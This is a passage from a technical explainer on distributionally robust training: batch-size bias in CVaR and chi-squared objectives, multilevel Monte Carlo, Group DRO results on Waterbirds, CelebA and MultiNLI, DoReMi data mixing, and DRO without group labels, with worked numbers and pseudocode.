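With a batch size of 1, the method is the same as ERM. In general, the bias is downward because the best threshold differs from batch to batch. The average of the batch minima can't be higher than the minimum of the average, which uses one threshold for all batches.

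The bias matters in training only if it leads to a different model. For model B the true CVaR is 2 and a batch of 10 gives 1.83 on average, so the method still selects B over A. Even a batch of 2 gives the minority a 19% share, above the 14% at which the two models tie. But the bias can change the result if a third model, C, has losses of 1 and 2.2. Its CVaR is 2.2, so B is the right choice. With a batch of 10, the estimate for C is 1.78, below B's 1.83, so the method selects C. With a batch of 100, it selects B.

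Small batches are especially risky when the developer wants to protect a very small subpopulation, because no example's weight can exceed the batch size. With batches of 32, a 1% subpopulation can receive at most 27% of the total weight on average, even if the developer sets $\alpha$ to 0.01.

### Reducing the bias

The simplest way to reduce the bias is to use a larger batch. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias for CVaR shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, up to a constant factor. For the chi-squared penalty it shrinks like $1/(\lambda n)$. The 90/10 population is a hard case for CVaR because the losses jump from 1 to 5 exactly where the worst tenth begins. If the losses vary smoothly around that point, the bias falls like $1/n$. For example, if the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR at 0.1 is 0.95. The bias is then 0.041 with a batch of 10 and 0.0045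 with a batch of 100.

Larger batches also reduce the noise in the gradient, so the developer can take larger steps. For CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. There is no such guarantee for the chi-squared ball.

Multilevel Monte Carlo gives the same average gradient as a very large batch without computing one at every step. Starting with a small base batch of size $n_0$, the procedure is:

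1. Pick a level $J$ at random, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. The highest level allowed takes the remaining probability.
2. Draw $2^Jn_0$ examples and compute the worst-case gradient on the first $n_0$.
3. Compute the worst-case gradient on all $2^Jn_0$ examples, and subtract the average of the worst-case gradients on the two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of picking $J$, and add it to the gradient from step 2.

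The difference in step 3 estimates how much the gradient changes, on average, when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the procedure picks each level, so on average the estimate includes the change from every doubling. With $n_0=10$ and seven levels, the expected gradient is the same as for a batch of 1,280, but the average step uses only 80 examples. The estimate is noisier, however, because the procedure multiplies a correction at the top level by 64.

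For convex losses, the table gives the order of the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, omitting logarithmic factors and constants such as the range of the loss.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-squared penalty | Chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Dual descent | $\alpha^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | no guarantee |
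| Batches, least favourable case | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-3}$ |

Only the full-batch entries depend on the size of the dataset. With 1.2 million examples, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the CVaR entries are 12 billion for the full batch and 100,000 for multilevel Monte Carlo. Levy and colleagues prove that no method that samples examples can improve on the multilevel rates for CVaR and the penalty by more than logarithmic factors.

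For the ball, the best known lower bound is $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-2}$, so a faster method may exist. The algorithm for this case splits the plausible values of $\lambda$ into ranges whose ends differ by a factor of 2, solves the problem on each range, and keeps the best result. This stops $\lambda$ from approaching zero.

### Measured costs and higher precision

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained image network. The largest task was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the computation needed to get within 2% of the best training objective with the chi-squared penalty, using four processors. An epoch is $N$ gradient evaluations.

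| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 7 | 850 |
| Batches of 50 | 5 | 116 |
| Batches of 500 | 5 | 29 |
| Batches of 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 |
| Batches of 50,000 | 22 | 50 |
| Full batch | 180 | 380 |

The best batch size needed 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than the full batch. The reduction was 27-fold for CVaR, 32-fold for the chi-squared ball, and 9- to 16-fold on the digits. Running time fell by less, about 23-fold in the setting with the 36-fold reduction, and batches of 10 took longer than the full batch because they made little use of parallel processing.

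Multilevel Monte Carlo, the best method in theory, did not reach the 2% target within its budget of 30 epochs. Ordinary batches did better than their guarantee suggests. The bias in the estimated risk was as large as the theory predicts, but the models that minimised the batch objective were still close to optimal. Levy and colleagues suggest that the bias may be nearly the same for all the candidate models, which would leave their ranking unchanged. That need not hold for other data, as model C shows. On the digits, batches of 50 never reached the 2% target for the chi-squared ball, though batches of 500 did.

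Robust training reduced the loss on the worst group of digits by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM. It reduced the loss on the ten worst ImageNet classes by 5.6% to 9%, and average accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

The batch method is slow when the developer needs an accurate solution, because its computation grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so each extra decimal place takes 100 times as much computation. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) gives an algorithm whose computation grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each extra decimal place adds about the same amount. The algorithm stores the most recent loss, weight and gradient for every example, refreshes one block of them at each step, and uses them to cancel most of the sampling noise.

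The full-batch method also has a logarithmic rate under the same conditions, but its bound contains a term proportional to $N/(\mu\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the strength of the penalty on divergence and $\mu$ is the strength of a squared penalty on the parameters. The corresponding term in DRAGO's bound grows only with the square root of that ratio, so a 10,000-fold increase in the ratio makes the term 100 times larger. The guarantee requires smooth, convex losses and both penalties. The total computation still grows with $N$, and storing a gradient for every example is impractical for a large neural network.

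### Convex losses and neural networks

The guarantees above depend on convex losses, which ensure that every local minimum of the worst-case risk is also a global minimum. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and the usual guarantee for these is only that the algorithm finds a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. The worst-case risk at that point may be far above the lowest achievable.

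The batch method needs no changes for non-convex losses. Levy and colleagues' results on bias and variance don't assume convexity, so a large enough batch still gives a good estimate of the worst-case risk. Convergence is harder to prove, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show why in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* with a one-parameter example. The loss grows like $x^2$, and both it and its gradient have bounded noise. The chi-squared penalty squares large losses, so the robust objective grows like $x^4$. With the threshold held at zero, the objective's curvature is nearly 70 times as great at $x=10$ as at $x=1$, so a step size small enough for $x=10$ is far too small for $x=1$. The variance of its gradient is also unbounded.

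Jin and colleagues average recent gradients and divide the result by its length, so that every step covers the same distance. For smooth losses and divergences such as chi-squared, this reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations, which is also the best possible rate for ordinary smooth non-convex training. This result doesn't cover CVaR, because its objective has a kink at the threshold. They replace CVaR with a smoothed version, for which plain stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rate. An earlier smoothing method needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ evaluations.

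*From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) addresses problems with several robust objectives at once. It limits the size of updates to the model and threshold and, separately, to the weights on the objectives. The limits don't depend on the problem's smoothness or noise, which developers seldom know. Combined with large batches, the limits reduce the number of iterations in the convergence bound.

Many networks also have losses with kinks, because their units switch on and off abruptly. In *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Distributionally Robust Non-Convex Learning*, Gürbüzbalaban, Ruszczyński and Zhu (2020) gave what they believe was the first method with a convergence proof for a broad class of such losses, though without a rate. There is a known rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ if adding a large enough quadratic makes the loss convex. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*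 (2026) uses this result for an uncertainty set in which the adversary can move examples. Each step then requires globally solving a problem that is in general non-convex, whereas with an f-divergence ball the adversary's problem stays easy however complicated the network is.

### A recipe

The batch method is the sensible default. For CVaR, a batch size of $10/\alpha$ is a reasonable start. This gives 100 in the 90/10 example and 500 for the digits at $\alpha=0.02$, where 500 was the fastest size tested. For the chi-squared objectives, a batch size of 500 worked on both of Levy and colleagues' datasets. The best step size grew in proportion to the batch size up to a batch size of about 5,000.

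If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the developer can compute the losses first, find the weights, and then compute gradients in smaller pieces, skipping examples with zero weight. The developer should use held-out data to decide when to stop training. With CVaR on the digits, the models performed best on test data before epoch 50, although the training objective took more than 115 epochs to converge. The batch losses recorded during training understate the worst-case risk, so the recipe includes recomputing it on complete datasets.

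```
function WEIGHTS(loss[1..n], objective):       # weights sum to 1
    if all losses are equal:
        return 1/n for every example

    if objective is CVaR at level alpha:
        m = floor(alpha * n)
        give 1/(alpha * n) to each of the m largest losses
        give 1 - m/(alpha * n) to the next largest, 0 to the rest

    if objective is chi-squared with penalty lambda:
        bisect eta between min(loss) - lambda and max(loss)
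            until mean(max(loss - eta, 0)) = lambda
        w[i] = max(loss[i] - eta, 0) / (n * lambda)

    if objective is halved chi-squared with radius rho:
        t = number of examples tied for the largest loss
        if 1 + 2*rho >= n/t:
            give 1/t to each of those t examples, 0 to the rest
        else:
            bisect eta between mean(loss) - sd(loss)/sqrt(2*rho)
                           and max(loss)
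                until mean(max(loss - eta, 0)^2)
                      = (1 + 2*rho) * mean(max(loss - eta, 0))^2
            w[i] = max(loss[i] - eta, 0) / sum(max(loss - eta, 0))
    return w

repeat until the held-out risk stops improving:
    for each batch in one pass through the training data:
        draw n examples at random
        compute their losses under the current theta
        w = WEIGHTS(losses, objective)
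        g = sum of w[i] * gradient of loss[i], holding w fixed
        update theta along -g, with momentum 0.9
    compute the losses on the complete training set and held-out set
    for each set:
        w = WEIGHTS(losses, objective)
        record the risk, sum of w[i] * loss[i]
    save theta if its held-out risk is the lowest so far
return the saved theta
```

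## Training against the worst of several labelled groups

Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever labelled group has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used it to train large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The developer uses the group labels to train and tune the model, but the finished model makes predictions without them.

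### The multiplicative weight update

The obvious algorithm trains at each step on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, had used something close to this, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. Group DRO shifts the weights gradually instead. Each of the $m$ groups starts with a weight $q_g=1/m$, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

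1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

With batches, the algorithm can update several groups at once. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.5. The first weight becomes $0.5\,e^{0.1}=0.553$ and the second becomes $0.5\,e^{0.6}=0.911$. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.92 after five updates and 0.99 after ten. But the extra weight normally lowers the second group's loss, and the weights stop moving once the two losses are equal.

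For convex losses, the worst-group loss of the model averaged over $T$ steps approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Doubling the number of groups at least quadruples the steps needed for the same bound. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. Training takes less than 5% longer than ERM with the same number of passes through the data. GR-DPO, a method for training language models on the preferences of people who disagree, uses the same update.

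### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In each, the correct label usually occurs with another feature, such as the background of a photograph. Each group is one combination of label and feature. In MultiNLI, the language dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used negations such as "never", so a model can do well on average by treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

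| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 (bird type and background) | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 4 (hair colour and gender) | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 6 (relation and presence of a negation) | 206,175 | 1,521 implications with a negation |

They started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and first trained them to convergence with the usual settings. Models trained with either ERM or Group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. But on test data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with either method, and on MultiNLI it was less than a point higher with Group DRO than with ERM.

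The reason is that a network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, and therefore in any mixture of the groups. A model that is optimal for ERM is then also optimal for Group DRO, and the adversary can barely raise the training loss by reweighting the groups. If the two losses in the example above were 0.001 and 0.002, the update would change the weights only from 0.5 each to 0.4999 and 0.5001.

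The network fails on the test data because it has memorised the small group without learning a rule that works for new members. The group's 56 photographs of waterbirds are easy to memorise, and because the algorithm draws each group equally often, it shows each photograph about 21 times in 4,795 draws.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore used two methods to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was to increase weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping. They trained the image networks for one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for 3 passes instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

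| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

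When a network can't fit every training example, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training examples, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this difference carried over to new images. However, it worsened ERM's worst-group results on both image datasets, so comparing the two methods only at the same regularisation strength would be misleading.

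Weight decay helped in some cases, but on MultiNLI none of the seven strengths tested improved worst-group accuracy over training without it, and only early stopping helped.

The account also doesn't fully explain Waterbirds, where Group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM with the usual settings, even though both fitted all the training data. One possible reason is that the group weights can affect which features the network learns early in training, while losses are still high.

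### An allowance for small groups

Even with strong weight decay, the smallest group in Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 percentage points between training and test accuracy, and the largest had a gap of only 1.0. A training loss of 0.1 therefore promises less for a small group than for a large one. Sagawa and colleagues add an allowance for the expected gap to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes:

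$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

At $C=2$, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. A training loss of 0.10 on the small group then counts as much as a loss of 0.33 on the large one. The allowance doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient and affects training only through the group weights. In ERM it would only add a constant to the average loss. It also can't help a network that has already fitted all the training data, because putting more weight on the small group has almost no effect when that group's gradient is close to zero.

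With the allowance, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, while $C=4$ favoured the small groups to the detriment of the large ones.

Sagawa and colleagues then tuned the regularisation for each method, and the allowance for Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 91.4% with Group DRO and 63.7% with ERM on Waterbirds, 88.9% and 47.8% on CelebA, and 77.7% and 66.4% on MultiNLI. These are gains of 11 to 41 points, for a loss of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy. (Simply sampling every group equally often did nearly as well on the images, though not on MultiNLI.)

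Tuning was easier than usual because the researchers built Waterbirds themselves and could give the validation set as many waterbirds on land as on water. A random split would have left about 14 waterbirds on land for validation. One mistake among 14 birds changes the group's measured accuracy by 7 points, more than the gain from the allowance.

Later results vary. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results from a 2023 benchmark in which Group DRO reached 89.0% on the worst group in CelebA, almost exactly the original figure, against 62.6% for ERM. On Waterbirds it reached 78.6%, against 69.1% for ERM. The Waterbirds gain is about a third of the one Sagawa and colleagues reported, so a developer cannot count on the original improvement without careful tuning.

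Training against the worst group can still help when the group labels are imperfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features, such as glasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, these five labels defined 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% reached with the correct labels but far above ERM's 37.8%. But lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the developer has no label related to the feature that causes the errors.

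### Groups of unequal difficulty

The worst group's loss is a good target when every group can reach a low loss, but often some can't. A language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Even a perfect model can't predict every word with certainty, and its average loss would equal the entropy of the text, which is higher for varied news stories than for formulaic restaurant reviews. The group with the highest loss may therefore be the least predictable one, in which case more training on it would achieve very little.

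Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on group A, where the best attainable loss is 2.9, and a loss of 2.0 on group B, where the best attainable loss is 1.2. Group DRO increases the weight on A because its loss is higher, although that loss can fall by only 0.1. Subtracting the best attainable loss gives the excess loss, which is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, one update gives A a weight of 0.62 if it uses the raw losses and 0.41 if it uses the excess losses.

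The choice also affects which model comes out best. The table compares the current model with two alternatives.

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.00 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.8 |
| More weight on A | 2.95 | 2.4 | 2.95 | 1.2 |
| More weight on B | 3.10 | 1.4 | 3.10 | 0.2 |

Group DRO on raw losses selects the second model, which raises B's loss by 0.4 to lower A's by 0.05. Group DRO on excess losses selects the third. The same correction works in the earlier regression example, where a much noisier minority moved the robust slope from 5 to 7. Subtracting each group's noise variance returns the slope to 5, halfway between the two groups' true slopes.

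Nobody knows the attainable loss, so the developer has to estimate it with a reference model. An error that is the same for every group does no harm, because it leaves the differences between groups unchanged. But if the reference model has seen little of group B and can only get its loss on that group down to 1.9, B's excess loss appears to be 0.1, the same as A's, and the method treats a neglected group as a difficult one. A reference model trained on the same unbalanced data as the main model can easily have this fault.

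### Topic CVaR

Oren and colleagues applied excess loss to language models in 2019. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added 4.5 million sentences of news to the training data, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43. The data still contained as many review sentences as before, but they now made up only 10% of the total.

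Ordinary CVaR over sentences made the model much worse, with a perplexity above 80, because the sentences with the highest loss are often ungrammatical and unlike any realistic test data. Oren and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics and let the adversary change only the mix of topics. The adversary can multiply a topic's share by at most $1/\alpha$, as in CVaR, so it has fewer mixes to choose from than in Group DRO, where it can put all the weight on any group. The developer doesn't need to label anything by hand.

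They estimated the attainable loss for each topic by fitting a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. This model is far from the best possible, but it only has to capture how the topics differ in difficulty. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, which is less predictable than the reviews.

With all these parts, topic CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing about half the increase caused by adding news to the training data. It also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Choosing the wrong $\alpha$ raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. Training became unstable at small values of $\alpha$, so the researchers kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or above and every topic's weight at no less than a tenth of its normal value.

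### DoReMi

In topic CVaR the aim was a robust model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, wanted the weights instead. Developers of large language models have to decide how much web text, code, scientific writing and so on to include in the training data, and testing many mixtures at full scale is very expensive. DoReMi finds a mixture with small models:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
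2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO on its excess loss over the reference, treating each source of text as a group.
3. Average the group weights over the course of step 2.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in those proportions.

The large model is trained without an adversary, so the method does not guarantee that model's performance on its worst group. Step 2 adds another approximation. The update requires non-negative losses, so DoReMi sets the excess loss on a token (a word or part of a word) to zero whenever the proxy does better than the reference on it. Suppose the proxy is worse by 0.5 on half of a source's tokens and better by 0.5 on the rest. The true average excess loss is zero, but DoReMi records 0.25.

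Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters, and the large model had 8 billion. DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, a broad sample of web pages, from 11% to 61%, and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

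Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those that had lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that learning from the sources in between helps with everything else. When they replaced excess loss with the proxy's raw loss, most of these gains in accuracy did not appear.

Using a larger proxy helped only up to a point, although a larger proxy should imitate the large model better. With the 280-million-parameter proxy, the 8-billion-parameter model's average log perplexity fell from 1.64 to 1.40. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, it fell only to 1.54, and most of the added weight went to a different collection of web text. The 1-billion-parameter proxy was also worse than an ordinary model of its size on every source, which the researchers attribute to Group DRO training less well at larger scales.

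### What later data-mixture studies found

Newer tests show smaller gains. *DataFlex* (2026) reran DoReMi with a 3-billion-parameter model on SlimPajama, another collection of text from several sources. Using DoReMi's mixture instead of the sources' natural proportions lowered log perplexity from 3.409 to 3.358, a 5% reduction in perplexity. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.17% to 25.62%. Guessing gives 25%, so the exam result is almost no evidence about which mixture is better.

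*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) also used SlimPajama and reports a perplexity of 3.30 for DoReMi and 4.13 for equal shares. However, it describes DoReMi's gains as unstable and its results as worse on rare kinds of text. A simpler rule based on current losses reached 3.10, and the paper's own method reached 3.09. RegMix, which predicts the best mixture from many small training runs, did worse than equal shares, at 4.51.

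Yet Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) used a relative of RegMix to set the mixture for the language model Olmo 3, as they describe in *Olmix*. They trained many small models on different fixed mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, a version of this method improved results on downstream tasks by about 12% over natural proportions. They cite an earlier analysis that found weaknesses in DoReMi's update rule, but the 12% is not a comparison with DoReMi.

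*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that both approaches assume a mixture that is good for a small model is also good for a large one. The evidence on this is mixed. In the Olmix experiments, mixture rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation above 0.89 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), however, finds that the best mixture changes with model size, and that larger models benefit from more factual text and less mathematics and code.

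The weights can also be unstable. Large language models usually see each piece of text only once, so every update relies on a new, noisy estimate of the losses. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), this can make DoReMi's weights swing widely during training. *ProMix* (2026), which applies excess loss to demonstrations for training robots, warns that the weights can collapse onto the few sources with the largest excess loss, and adds a penalty to prevent this.

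With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ on departures from equal weights, for example, the adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{\text{excess}/\lambda}$. For the excess losses of 0.1 and 0.8 above, group B gets a weight of 0.67 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.999 at $\lambda=0.1$. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tests a KL penalty in the continued training of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but describes the experiment as preliminary.

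*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does the opposite of Group DRO and gives less weight to sources with high losses. In its simplified model of training, gradients from such sources are noisier, so the method multiplies each source's loss by roughly one over the square root of that loss. Group A, with a loss of 3.0, would get a coefficient 18% smaller than group B's. These weights are meant to speed up training, and a developer has no reason to expect them to protect the worst group.

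## Training when group labels are missing

Developers often cannot tell which users belong to a minority. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of US lenders, who may ask loan applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Group DRO cannot be used in such cases because it needs group labels, but CVaR and f-divergence balls need only the losses. They protect a minority to the extent that its members have high losses.

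### Typed digits among handwritten ones

Duchi and Namkoong tested this on a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. They created a minority group by replacing up to 10% of the images with typed digits in various fonts, and did not label which images were typed. The features came from a neural network they had trained in the ordinary way, so DRO affected only the linear classifier on top. They used the chi-squared ball, with radii up to 50. The table gives error rates on typed test digits.

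| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO ($\rho=50$) | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% | 35.63% | 38.39% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% | 21.06% | 14.27% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% | 7.97% | 7.97% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% | 1.77% | 0.39% |

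When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, DRO removed 71% of the errors on them. The error rate on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points and stayed below 1%. With smaller shares of typed digits, the overall gain was only 1 to 2 points, though it was larger for difficult digits such as 9. A radius of 50 fully covers subpopulations down to about 1% of the data, and it lets the adversary raise a share of 0.1% to at most 32%.

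When the training data contained no typed digits, DRO worsened performance on digit 6. The adversary could only give more weight to difficult handwritten digits, and a classifier that does well on untidy handwriting won't necessarily do well on unfamiliar fonts. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the effects are not always strong, and suspect this is because the typed digits differ from the worst case that DRO guards against.

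### Crime rates, dog breeds and a tilted plane

Their crime experiment had no distribution shift. They predicted the violent crime rate in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes, using 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test communities. They compared DRO with three standard ways of limiting the size of the coefficients. DRO had a similar or slightly higher median error but much smaller errors on the worst-predicted communities. As the radius grew from 0.001 to 10, the median error rose slowly and the maximum error fell. The theory predicts this trade-off, which limiting the coefficients did not produce.

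The results on dog breeds are harder to interpret. Duchi and Namkoong trained one classifier for each of 120 breeds, with 100 photographs per breed, and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the five with the highest scores. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% with ERM to 17% with DRO, or from roughly 2 correct answers to 12 out of about 72 test photographs. But accuracy over all breeds also rose, from 28% to 38%. DRO was expected to give up some average accuracy to do better on difficult breeds, so that trade-off can't fully explain the results. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO also acted as a regulariser, reducing overfitting.

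Class imbalance may also have contributed. Each classifier had to separate 100 photographs of its own breed from 11,900 of other breeds, and DRO could give more weight to that small minority. A developer could do the same without an adversary by giving the two classes equal total weight.

In the tilted-plane simulation from the first section, the model that did best under large tilts used $k=1.5$ and a radius of 0.5. It probably did best because its predictions were less confident. Duchi and Namkoong chose the direction of the tilt at random, so no method could have learned the new boundary from the training data.

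However, a classifier with smaller coefficients has a lower loss under a large tilt, because its scores are less extreme. Suppose the coefficient vector points in exactly the right direction for the training data and has length 2, which is about what ERM produces in a large sample. The average hinge loss is then 0.44 without a tilt and 2.36 when the plane has turned so far that the classes have swapped sides. With a length of 1, the losses are 0.51 and 1.65. DRO tends to produce shorter vectors because the flipped labels in the training data cause the largest losses. Shortening the vector does not improve accuracy, since both classifiers predict the same label for every point.

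### When badly served users leave

A high loss can do more harm over time if it drives people away. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains on data from its current users. If group $g$ has $\lambda_g$ users and its members have an average loss of $R_g$, the expected number in the next round is

$$\lambda_g'=\lambda_g\,\nu(R_g)+b_g$$

where $\nu(R_g)$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_g$ is the number of new users.

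In one of their examples, everyone in one group has the value −1 and everyone in the other has 1, and the model estimates a single number by minimising squared loss. If the groups are the same size, ERM returns 0 and gives both the same loss, but this balance is unstable. Suppose that a fraction $e^{-R_g}$ of each group stays after each round, that 1,000 people join each group in every round, and that the service starts with 3,160 users, 45% of them in the group at 1. ERM estimates −0.1, so the group at 1 has a loss of 1.21 and keeps 30% of its members, while the other has a loss of 0.81 and keeps 44%. The smaller group's share of users falls to 37% after ten rounds and 23% after twenty.

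DRO with a large enough radius keeps the estimate at 0, whatever each group's share. Each group then keeps 37% of its members, and the smaller group's share rises to 48% after one round and 49% after two.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that if the worst-case risk stays low enough in every round, a group that starts above the protected minimum share never falls below it. The required level depends on how users react to losses and how many new users arrive. Developers seldom know either, and the researchers admit the condition is hard to verify in practice.

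In one simulation, a classification service had two groups that started with the same number of users and similar accuracy. With ERM, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%.

They also tested a real autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They used ERM and DRO to train simple models that predict each word from the one before it, on mixtures of tweets that were between 10% and 90% African-American English. A thousand online workers then each used one of the models to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers put the answers into the formula above to project what would happen over repeated rounds. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5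 and the fraction who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

These are projections, since nobody left a service. The workers also did not have to speak the dialect they were typing. Their comments suggest that they cared more about the system completing slang than common words, which the training loss did not reflect.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with high losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

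### What one mistyped record can do

The people with high losses may not form a group. Some of the high losses may come from recording errors, and DRO gives those records extra weight too. Suppose someone typed one of the tens as 100 in the earlier sample of 90 records equal to 0 and 10 equal to 10. The table gives the estimate that minimises CVaR under squared loss.

| Level $\alpha$ | Correct records | One ten typed as 100 |
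|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 50 |

At $\alpha=0.05$ the adversary divides all the weight among the five records with the largest errors. For any estimate between 5 and 50, these are the mistyped record and four zeros, whose mean is 20. The estimate is therefore 20, which is twice the largest correct value and worse for the minority than the ERM estimate. Lowering $\alpha$ to protect smaller subpopulations gives the mistyped record more influence.

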